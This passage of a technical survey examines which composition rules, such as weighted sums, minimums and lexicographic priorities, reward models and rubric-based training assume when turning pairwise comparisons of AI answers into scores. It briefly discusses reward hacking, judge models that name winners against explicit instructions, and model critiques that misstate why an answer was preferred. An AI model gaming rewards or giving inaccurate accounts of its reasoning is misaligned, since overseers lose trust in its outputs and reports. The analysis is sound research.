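# Composition rules assumed when learning values from pairwise comparisons of AI outputs

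## What is a composition rule, and where does preference learning assume one?

A composition rule is a function that combines judgements of a thing's separate attributes into one overall value or preference. In AI training, the thing is usually a language model's answer, and the attributes include accuracy, clarity and safety. Someone who picks a readable answer with a small error over an error-free one that is hard to follow has traded accuracy against clarity, and the composition rule describes how. The rule might simply add up the attributes' scores, or it might reject every answer that contains an error and compare the rest only on clarity.

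Developers rarely ask people which composition rule they use. In preference learning, developers show people two answers, record the choice, and infer from many such choices what people value. Different composition rules can produce the same choices, so inferring values from choices often requires assuming a rule first. A wrong assumption can go unnoticed because the calculation still returns an estimate.

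### How comparisons train a model

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single score. Last, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores.

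A comparison consists of one prompt, two answers and an evaluator's choice between them. The evaluator may be a human annotator or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. Choices are attractive as data because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better the winner is (an early one for Claude had an eight-point scale), but in practice almost everyone keeps only which answer won.

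The reward model is a language model with a different ending. Developers typically take a pretrained model, remove the part that predicts the next word and add a linear layer that outputs one number, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). To train it on choices they need a formula that connects scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the chance that an evaluator prefers A is

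$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the chance the formula gave to the evaluator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer was ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it was behind by 1. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

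The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions, and a score on its own doesn't measure an amount of quality. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), using the model doesn't require believing that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve, and its appeal is that it yields a simple penalty to minimise.

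In the last stage the policy $\pi$ learns to produce high-scoring answers. Raheja and Pochhi give the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\,\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer, and the KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started as. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Some newer methods do without a separate reward model and keep the Bradley-Terry formula, but explicit reward models remain in commercial use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system in which Bradley-Terry scores guide the reinforcement learning.

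According to Lambert, this single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. Training then pushes the policy hard towards whatever trade-off among these the score happens to contain.

### Six rules and two pairs of answers

Suppose an evaluator marks answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy and on clarity, and (5,2) means accuracy 5 and clarity 2. How should those two marks combine?

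The sum adds the two marks. A weighted sum first multiplies each mark by a fixed weight, so accuracy can count for more or less than clarity. The product multiplies the marks, which penalizes an answer that is very poor on either attribute. Under the minimum, an answer is worth only its lower mark. Economists call weighted versions of the product and the minimum the Cobb-Douglas and Leontief functions. A threshold rule requires a certain level of some attribute. Here, an answer with clarity below 3 loses to any answer with clarity of 3 or more, and the sum can decide when both pass or both fail. A lexicographic rule compares answers on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break a tie, the way a dictionary orders words. It has two versions here, accuracy first or clarity first.

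Two comparisons are enough to set these rules at odds.

| Rule | (5,2) against (3,3) | (5,1) against (2,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (5,2) wins, 7 to 6 | (5,1) wins, 6 to 5 |
| Product | (5,2) wins, 10 to 9 | (2,3) wins, 6 to 5 |
| Minimum | (3,3) wins, 3 to 2 | (2,3) wins, 2 to 1 |
| Clarity of at least 3 | (3,3) wins; (5,2) fails | (2,3) wins; (5,1) fails |
| Lexicographic, accuracy first | (5,2) wins, 5 to 3 | (5,1) wins, 5 to 2 |
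| Lexicographic, clarity first | (3,3) wins, 3 to 2 | (2,3) wins, 3 to 1 |

The sum is compensatory, meaning that enough of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. Three extra points of accuracy outweigh two missing points of clarity, so (5,1) wins. For an evaluator who puts clarity first lexicographically, no amount of extra accuracy makes up for lower clarity. The product is also compensatory, but losing a point reduces it by a larger proportion when the mark is already low, which is why it disagrees with the sum about (5,1) but not about (5,2).

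The product also illustrates an interaction, which means that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. One more point of clarity adds 5 to the product if accuracy is 5 and only 2 if accuracy is 2, but it always adds 1 to the sum. Taking logarithms removes this interaction, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Logarithms also preserve the order of positive numbers, so ranking answers by accuracy times clarity gives the same order as ranking them by log accuracy plus log clarity. The product is therefore not a weighted sum of the raw marks, but it belongs to the wider family of additive rules, which apply a separate function to each attribute before adding. Measurement theory gives the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for some additive rule to fit them.

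Two comparisons are also very little evidence. In the table, the product ranks (5,2) and (2,3) as the better outputs, and so does a weighted sum with 37% of the weight on accuracy and 63% on clarity.

### Combining, choosing and merging

Preference learning makes at least three assumptions to get from an evaluator's opinion of an answer's attributes to the final score, and they are easy to confuse.

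One kind of composition rule describes how a single evaluator gets from attributes to an overall view. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, treat this step as a function from marks on separate criteria to an overall mark. In one of their examples, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR mark a paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and also give it an overall rating. The composition rule is the function from the three marks to the rating. Kitch and Shah assume only that a better mark on one criterion never lowers the rating, but they report that researchers typically assume a linear function or some extension of one.

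Preference learning also requires an assumption about how overall values become choices, since people do not choose with perfect consistency. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, use the term "link function" for the curve that converts a gap between two scores into a probability. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, and the older Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal curve. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of being chosen under the logistic curve and 84% under the normal curve in its standard form. Both curves use only the overall scores, which could be a sum, a product or a minimum of scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. Saying that a method "assumes Bradley-Terry" therefore doesn't specify which composition rule it assumes.

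The remaining assumption concerns people who disagree. Developers usually pool the choices of many evaluators and fit one reward model to them. Social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions, addresses how to merge conflicting preferences, which is a different problem from composition. According to Flanigan and Si, the difficulty across people is defining a fair rule from outside, while the difficulty within one person is learning how that person wants to settle the trade-off.

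The link function and the pooling still matter, because both affect what we can learn about composition from comparisons. Suppose an evaluator compares (5,2) and (3,3) by their products, 10 and 9. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses these products as scores, it predicts that (5,2) wins 73% of the time. If it uses their logarithms, it predicts 10/19, or about 53%. The ranking of the answers is the same either way. An analyst who infers fine details of the composition rule from choice frequencies therefore relies on the link function being right.

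Pooling evaluators' choices can cause worse errors. If half the evaluators always put accuracy first and half always put clarity first, they will split evenly between (5,2) and (3,3). A reward model fitted to the pooled choices will then give the two answers about the same score, even though no evaluator thinks they are equally good.

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person forced to choose can have strong reasons for both options (saving one's mother or a thousand strangers) or hardly any reason for either (letting a trolley hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich). A single score gap is near zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. They prove that score-based models such as Bradley-Terry correspond to the special case in which a person never gets stuck in either way and each choice can be judged without regard to what the system does elsewhere.

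### Where the rule gets in

An ordinary reward model takes in text and always outputs a single score, with no explicit step for combining attributes such as accuracy and clarity. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of features learned in training, but those features may already encode a minimum or a threshold. The architecture therefore places little restriction on how named attributes combine into the score.

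The assumption becomes much stronger once a designer splits quality into named attributes and has to recombine them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), several judges each score one facet of an answer. A designer could average the scores, which is a composition rule with equal weights, but this system learns the combining function from data.

There is a similar gap in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, uses to check an answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most twelve words. Each passes two of the rubric's four criteria and fails the two that the other passes. If the criteria about options and cost have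 a weight of 0.35 each and the other two have 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric doesn't specify weights, so it supports neither result.

When no composition rule is specified, a judge model may apply one that nobody chose. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact pass-or-fail comparison on every criterion, forbade weights, priorities and majority voting, and told the models to declare a conflict undecided. Without a reasoning step, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Many of those picks changed when the two answers were swapped, which suggests position bias. But 577 did not change, and all of them went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria. This amounts to summing the criteria with equal weights, which the instructions had ruled out.

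When the instructions spelled out what to do, reasoning reduced violations to 2 in 9,720 judgements. But it could not supply a trade-off that the rubric left out. Judging ordinary answers under such a rubric, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without declaring the premise it needed in 29.8% of 400 verified conflicts. If judges like these label the comparisons for a reward model, the training data will reflect their composition habits as well as their opinions.

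### Imposed rules and tested rules

An imposed rule is a composition rule that somebody fixed before seeing the data and never compared with an alternative. A tested rule is one that somebody checked against data that could have led them to reject it. The same formula can be imposed in one study and tested in another.

Estimating the weights in a weighted sum does not test whether evaluators use a weighted sum. Suppose that some evaluators judge each output by the minimum of its accuracy and clarity scores. With accuracy listed first, they pick (3,3) over (5,2), and (2,3) over (5,1). An analyst who assumes a weighted sum can reproduce both choices by giving accuracy less than a third of the weight, and will report that these people care more than twice as much about clarity as about accuracy, even though the minimum treats the two attributes alike.

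One more comparison would expose the mistake. Evaluators who go by the minimum choose (3,3) over (2,5). A weighted sum agrees only if accuracy has more than two thirds of the weight, but the earlier choices require it to have less than a third. If evaluators never make errors, the three choices together rule out every weighted sum. They don't rule out every additive rule, since one whose curve flattens enough at high marks can fit all three. Real evaluators make errors, so a real test needs repeated choices and statistics.

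Researchers often skip even the simple checks. Kitch and Shah cite a 2025 survey by Jones and colleagues, published in a biomedical journal, of 83 papers that assumed a linear model and needed to check that assumption. Only 15 checked it directly. Those papers were not about AI training, but researchers in that field have the same habit.

The term "composition rule" comes from mathematical psychology, which treated the rule as a hypothesis rather than an assumption. Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, imagines a consumer who states the most they would pay for various bundles of bread, wine and beer. If the rule is additive, it must be possible to assign a value to each quantity of each good so that the sums rank the bundles as the consumer did. If wine and beer affect each other's value, there may be no such values, and the theorist needs a more complicated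 rule. Tversky also shows how to test rival rules against each other. Clark Hull held that performance depends on learning × drive × incentive, and Kenneth Spence that it depends on learning × (drive + incentive). The two theories predict the same order when any one factor is held fixed, so an experimenter has to vary all three to tell which is right.

Market researchers adopted the name and part of the mathematics in the 1970s, under the label conjoint analysis, but mostly dropped the test. They wanted to know how much each feature of a product was worth to buyers, and an additive rule gave them that directly as a set of weights. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (Green and Srinivasan, 1990) reports that studies typically estimated the separate effect of each attribute and assumed there were no interactions. Many studies had too few product descriptions to do much else. The average commercial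 study had 16, covering eight attributes at three levels each. An additive rule with a free value for every level already needs 17 parameters (two per attribute and a constant), so no data were left over to check the rule.

Green and Srinivasan reasonably defended additive models on the grounds that they predict well. Models with interaction terms often forecast worse because the error from estimating the extra parameters outweighs the gain in realism, and an additive model can predict well even when buyers decide in a non-compensatory way. This may be good enough for a company that wants to forecast sales, but it is a weaker defence for anyone who reads the weights as a record of what people value. The textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* warns that if a fast processor is worth more in a laptop with a good screen, leaving out that interaction biases the weights for both processor and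 screen.

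## Which composition rules do current training methods use?

Most training methods that score attributes separately combine the scores with a weighted sum. They differ mainly in how developers choose the weights. Some fit them to comparisons, some set them all equal, and some ask a language model for them. A smaller group of methods gives one attribute, usually harmlessness, a minimum level or first priority, so that high scores on other attributes cannot simply make up for a low score on that one. Few of these projects checked whether evaluators combine attributes the way the method assumes.

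### Holistic reward models

The ordinary reward model names no attributes at all. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write its score as

$$r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a long list of features that the network computes from prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $w$ holds one weight per feature. Even a minimum fits inside this weighted sum. Suppose one feature is accuracy, $a$, and another is $\max(0,a-c)$, where $c$ is clarity. With weights of 1 and −1, the last layer outputs

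$$a-\max(0,a-c)=\min(a,c).$$

An answer with accuracy 5 and clarity 2 gets 5 − 3 = 2, and an answer with accuracy 2 and clarity 5 gets 2 − 0 = 2.

The developer specifies only that each answer gets a single score and which link function to use, and some preferences don't fit even those assumptions. The model learns everything else during training. Because nobody states a composition rule, there is none to test against the comparisons. A model that predicts 80% of choices correctly might be using a sum, a minimum or some function without a name.

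Generative reward models write a critique of both answers before picking one, but the critique may not reflect why a human would prefer that answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such critiques with those of human annotators and found that 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one of their examples, a model describes two answers about the French Revolution as factually correct and picks one for its better structure. The human annotator picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors, so the model's critique attributes to structure a preference that the human based on accuracy.

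### Weights fitted to comparisons

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, made the composition explicit. They chose 13 attributes, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and asked a language model to score every answer on each from 1 to 10. They added answer length as a fourteenth attribute and rescaled each set of scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then fitted a logistic regression to human choices:

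$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(y_1)-r_c(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

Here $r_c$ is the score on attribute $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of attribute scores inside it. The data determine the weights, but the developers fixed the list of attributes and the choice to add their scores.

One example is a question about the history of the *Mona Lisa*. One answer correctly places the painting in the Louvre and attributes it to Leonardo, while the other says "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. The table uses the three attributes that had the largest weights when GPT-3.5 did the scoring.

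| Attribute | Weight | Correct answer | False answer | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.258 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.264 |

The last column adds up to 0.522, which the logistic curve converts to a 63% chance that an evaluator prefers the correct answer. Elsewhere in the data, GPT-3.5 gave the one-word answer "angel" a detail score of −0.569. If the correct answer had been terse and received that same score, the detail term would be −0.580, the total would drop to −0.058, and the evaluator would have a 51% chance of preferring the false answer.

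In the sum, added detail raises the score at the same rate whether or not the details are true. An evaluator might well think that detail makes a false answer no better, or even worse, but the formula has no interaction term to represent this.

The weights are also hard to interpret, because many of the attributes overlap and the regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions. When Go and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with the smaller Flan-T5 as the scorer, the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037 and the weight on readability fell from 0.184 to −0.120, even though the human choices came from the same dataset.

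Go and colleagues compared their compositional reward model with a holistic one, using each to pick the best of 16 answers. On one dataset, Claude 2, the judge, preferred the holistic model's picks to a randomly chosen answer 59% of the time. It preferred the compositional model's picks 74% of the time with Flan-T5 as the scorer and 81% with GPT-3.5. But Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone reached 71%, with a standard error of 3 points, so most of the advantage did not come from combining scores. They never tried another way of combining the 14 scores, so the experiment gives little evidence for or against summing them.

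### Reward models with several heads

A multi-head reward model produces a separate score for each attribute from one shared network. Developers usually turn these into a single reward with

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y),$$

where $r_k$ is the score from head $k$. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, describe this approach, linear scalarisation, as widely used for training with several objectives. They treat each user's preference as a list of weights and prove that a small set of models can serve every such list almost optimally. The guarantee doesn't extend to someone who judges each answer by its weakest attribute, since no list of weights describes that person. Kim and colleagues also warn that weights can mislead the people who choose them. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that weights of 0.75 and 0.25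 produce a model they did not want.

The simplest choice is to weight all attributes equally. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two kinds of head on one network. One learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the other learns to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The final reward can be the comparison score, the plain mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two. Policies trained on the comparison score alone did about as well as those trained on the average of both. Developers can use this result to choose between heads, but the method always combines the attribute scores with a plain mean.

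Zhang and colleagues want attribute scores to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. They argue that a policy cannot maximise the overall score while neglecting any attribute. This is true at the maximum, but when scores are well below it, a mean lets a two-point gain in helpfulness offset a two-point loss on another attribute. Using the minimum attribute score instead would give much stronger protection. Their main theorem also shows only that, under certain conditions, a high comparison score guarantees a decent average across attributes, so one attribute could still be very poor.

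Other developers set unequal weights by a formula. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They found that the more evenly a rule's ratings spread over the scale, the worse the rule predicted human choices, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset. They measure this spread by entropy $H_k$ and set

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

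with $\tau=2$ by default. If one rule's entropy is lower by 1, it gets about 1.65 times the weight. These weights beat equal and random ones on a safety benchmark, but they measure how concentrated the ratings are rather than how much anyone cares about the rule. If almost every answer got the same rating on some rule, that rule would receive a large weight whatever its importance. And the alternatives that used several rules were again weighted sums.

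A more flexible option is to let the weights change with the prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, sets them with a small extra network called a gating network. It can put most of the weight on safety when someone asks about medicines and on style when someone asks for a poem. Li and colleagues object that such a network needs more training data and makes the weights harder to interpret.

Prompt-dependent weights allow an interaction between the prompt and an attribute, but still none between two attributes of an answer. If the gate gives clarity a weight of 0.2 for some prompt, an extra point of clarity adds 0.2 to every answer to that prompt, including a completely inaccurate one. (A head labelled "clarity" may have picked up some accuracy in training, so the restriction applies to the head scores and not strictly to the words on the labels.)

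The extra flexibility also makes a wrong rule harder to detect. The earlier evaluator, who judges each answer by its lowest score, made three choices that no weighted sum can fit: (3,3) over (5,2), (2,3) over (5,1), and (3,3) over (2,5), with accuracy listed first. The gate cannot fit them either if all three comparisons concern one prompt. But if each concerns a different prompt, the gate can fit them all by giving accuracy a low weight on the first two and a high weight on the third. When each prompt appears in only one comparison and neither answer is better on every attribute, some set of weights will fit either choice. The developer may then conclude that people's priorities vary by topic, when people are actually applying one rule that isn't a weighted sum.

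Decomposed reward models, which Luo and colleagues introduced, start without named attributes. They take the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one for about 550,000 comparisons, and run principal component analysis on these differences. This standard technique finds the directions along which data vary most, each at right angles to the others. Every direction $w_i$ becomes a reward head. For a new user, the method weights each head by how well it predicts a small sample of that user's choices, and adds:

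$$\sum_i k_i\,w_i^\top\phi(x,y)=\Big(\sum_i k_i w_i\Big)^{\!\top}\phi(x,y).$$

The right-hand side shows that the combination is itself a linear head on the same features. The method makes it easy to find a head that suits a given user, but it allows only composition rules that a single head could already express.

Some of the heads match recognisable qualities. With a model built on Gemma 2B, one head picked the preferred answer in 96% of comparisons about humour, against 69% for an ordinary single head. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 heads using the test questions themselves, which inflates the result. In tests on new users, they compared their heads with a single trained head, an ensemble of trained heads, and random heads. The ensembles again combined heads by weighted addition.

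### Rubrics

The composition rule is easiest to see in rubric-based training, because a designer has to write it down. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to compute a reward from a rubric. Explicit aggregation uses a formula to combine a judge's verdicts on the individual criteria, while implicit aggregation gives the judge the whole rubric and asks for one overall score.

The usual explicit formula is a normalised weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which calls it the standard choice, gives a version with penalties:

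$$R=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}\right).$$

The verdict $s_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is negative for behaviour the answer should avoid. Clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. For example, a rubric might have two desirable criteria, worth 5 and 3, and one penalty of −4. An answer that meets both criteria but incurs the penalty gets (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 5/8 = 0.625.

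*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives positive credit for each penalty avoided and divides by the total size of all the weights, so the same two answers get 8/12 and 9/12. Apart from clipping, this is the first formula with a constant added and the scale changed. Those two changes make no difference to GRPO, the training algorithm in both papers, because it subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Clipping has a small effect, because an answer that meets only the second criterion and incurs the penalty scores −1/8 under the first formula and is then raised to 0, the same score as an answer that meets no criteria and incurs no penalty.

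With yes-or-no verdicts, a weighted sum is also the most general additive rule, because a straight line can fit any two points. Only interactions between criteria could make the rule more general. A weighted sum is compensatory, so an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this in training experiments that change only the aggregation.

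Much of the recent work tries to improve the weighted sum by finding better weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which equal weights fail. An answer that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing beats one that correctly says Paris. Yang and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair is more important, presenting every pair in both orders. They put a fixed ratio $\alpha$ in a matrix wherever one criterion wins, and 1 wherever neither does. The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the exact ratios if the judgements are consistent and a compromise if they are not.

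Across six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking a model for numerical weights directly changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in either direction. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. After training with their weights, a small Qwen model scored 23.5 on a standard chat benchmark, compared with 19.1 after training with equal weights and 16.7 before this training.

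Even with better weights, a response can make up for a wrong answer by meeting enough minor criteria. Suppose the Paris rubric has exactly three criteria, and the model rates correctness as more important than the heading or the closing, which it rates equally. The weights are then $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$ for correctness and $1/(\alpha+2)$ for each of the others. With $\alpha=2$, a right answer with no heading or closing ties at 0.5 with a wrong answer that has both. With $\alpha=3$, the right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4, but the wrong answer would win if it met four minor criteria instead of two. Yang and colleagues varied the weights but always summed the scores, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether summing was the problem.

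*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the choice of weights, which rescale each criterion's contribution, from the choice of aggregation method, which determines how each score is transformed and how the scores combine. It proposes passing each score through a curve that flattens beyond the typical low and high scores in the current group of answers. The rule is additive, with curves in place of straight lines and no interactions between criteria. Because the curve depends on the group, the same answer can earn different rewards in different groups.

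Other designs let criteria interact. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph to record which criteria depend on others, then adjusts each score based on the connected ones before adding them. An answer might then earn little for explaining a calculation well if the calculation is wrong. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safe agents, groups criteria into dimensions and gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict criterion. It then takes a weighted average of the dimensions, so strong results elsewhere can still offset the penalty. Its developers chose the weights by experiment.

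In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) combine a sum with pass-or-fail rules. They select pairs of answers for training using the sum of criterion scores, weighted from 1 to 3. But an answer can serve as the good example only if it gets full marks on the essential criteria, with at most one partial mark. The bad example must fail an essential criterion or get partial marks on at least two. Extra background information can therefore raise a fundamentally wrong answer's total, but can't make it a good example. In their main experiment, selecting pairs this way did better than selecting them by final outcome (82.7 against 75.8 on average over three benchmarks). The experiment did not compare the mixed rule with a plain sum.

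Implicit aggregation leaves the judge model to combine the criteria without a stated formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives the judge a label for each criterion's importance and writes the result as $r=f_\phi(x,y,\{d_j\})$, where $f_\phi$ is the judge itself and $\{d_j\}$ are the criteria. That function could include vetoes and interactions, or it could be close to a simple count. Pan and colleagues found something close to a count when they gave judge models conflicting criteria, even though they told the models not to count. Unlike most projects, *Rubrics as Rewards* examines both explicit and implicit aggregation, but such a comparison can only show which reward is more useful for training. If the implicit version does better, the judge might be using a better composition rule, which nobody has written down, or it might be judging the individual criteria better.

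### Constraints, thresholds and priorities

Some developers reject free compensation from the start, usually because they do not want a model to trade safety for helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harm. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d.$$

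The limit $d$ applies to the average cost, so very harmless answers to some prompts can offset a harmful answer to another. Training enforces the limit with a multiplier $\lambda$ that rises when the average cost is above $d$ and falls when it is below. At any given moment, the policy is therefore maximising the weighted sum $r-\lambda c$. The constraint determines the weight, but helpfulness can still compensate for harm within an individual answer at that rate.

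*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea while a model is writing, without retraining it. The inspiration is Herbert Simon's notion of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. The method maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of each other reward above a threshold. At each step, the chance of choosing the next token $z$ in state $s$ is proportional to

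$$\pi_0(z\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta_1}\sum_i\lambda_i Q_i(s,z)\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta_1$ controls how far the method may depart from it, and $Q_i$ is the expected final value of reward $i$ if the model continues with $z$. This again contains a weighted sum. The method recalculates the weights at every step, and an attribute that is comfortably above its threshold gets a weight of zero.

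To justify thresholds, the researchers generated 20 answers per prompt and sorted them by a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers above −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further gained little. This is a reasonable argument against maximising harmlessness indefinitely. But the test measured only harmlessness, so it cannot show how people weigh harmlessness against helpfulness.

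They also compared their method with one that maximises a weighted combination of rewards. With the harmlessness threshold set to give a 50% win-or-tie rate, theirs did 22.3% better on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but worse on harmlessness. The two methods traded off these goals differently, so a weighted sum with more weight on helpfulness might have given the same result.

SPA, short for Self-Priority Alignment, uses a lexicographic rule. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, have a model write several answers, score them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then write an improved one. For training, answer $y$ beats $y'$ if

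$$G_a(y)>G_a(y')\quad\text{or}\quad G_a(y)=G_a(y')\ \text{and}\ G_b(y)>G_b(y'),$$

where $G_a$ is the harmlessness score and $G_b$ the helpfulness score. (In some experiments honesty takes the place of harmlessness.)

Other steps in SPA weaken the lexicographic rule in practice. SPA keeps a prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores. Any rule that rewards both attributes would rank that answer first, so the priority can matter only in pairs of the original answers. SPA also gives each training pair a weight that grows with the difference between the answers' total scores. Suppose one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6. The lexicographic rule prefers the first, but both totals are 13, so the pair gets a weight of zero and has no effect on training.

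Huang and colleagues compared SPA with training on weighted combinations of the two scores, in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1 in favour of harmlessness. On a safety dataset, SPA scored 9.90 for harmlessness and 7.14 for helpfulness on ten-point scales. The 9:1 mixture matched it on harmlessness but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness. The priority ordering may not be the cause of this substantial gap, because SPA also had an improvement step, filters and its own training formula. The 8:2 mixture was less harmless than the 6:4 mixture (9.30 against 9.87) despite its greater weight on harmlessness, which suggests a good deal of noise.

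The ranking also depends on how one combines the results. Although SPA is built on strict priority, Huang and colleagues summarise the results with a weighted average that counts harmlessness 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness. SPA comes first at all three weights, but a rival method called Self-Criticism, which scored 9.65 and 7.68, would come first if harmlessness and helpfulness counted equally.

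The table lists what each method assumes and what its developers compared. Comparing trained models can show that one rule produces better outputs than another, but not whether evaluators use that rule.

| Method | Composition rule | What is learned | Was the rule tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic reward model | None stated; one score, linear in learned features | Features and their weights | No stated rule to test |
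| Compositional preference models (Go and colleagues) | Weighted sum of attribute scores | Weights | No; compared with a holistic model |
| Joint comparison and attribute heads (Zhang and colleagues) | Plain mean of attribute scores | Both kinds of head | No; compared which heads to use |
| Entropy weighting (Li and colleagues) | Weighted sum | Attribute scores; a formula sets the weights | No; compared mainly sets of weights |
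| ArmoRM | Weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prompt | Attribute scores and gating network | Not testable with one comparison per prompt |
| Decomposed reward models (Luo and colleagues) | Weighted sum of heads | Heads, and weights for each user | No; compared sets of heads |
| Rubric, explicit aggregation | Normalised weighted sum | Usually nothing; people or models supply the weights | Usually not; *Rubrics as Rewards* also examines implicit aggregation |
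| Rubric, implicit aggregation | Unknown function inside the judge | Nothing beyond the judge's own training | Only as a training reward |
| Safe RLHF | Maximum reward under a limit on average harm | Reward, cost and multiplier | Not against evaluators' own rule |
| Satisficing (*Bounded Rationality for LLMs*) | One reward maximised, others kept above thresholds | Nothing new; weights calculated at each step | Outputs compared with those of a weighted sum |
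| SPA (Huang and colleagues) | Lexicographic, harmlessness or honesty first | Policy | Outputs compared with those of weighted sums, but other steps differed |

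## What must preferences be like for a sum over attributes to represent them?

Write an option as $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, with one entry per attribute, and write $x\succsim y$ when an evaluator likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. An additive rule represents the evaluator's preferences if there are curves $f_1,\dots,f_n$, one per attribute, such that, for every pair of options,

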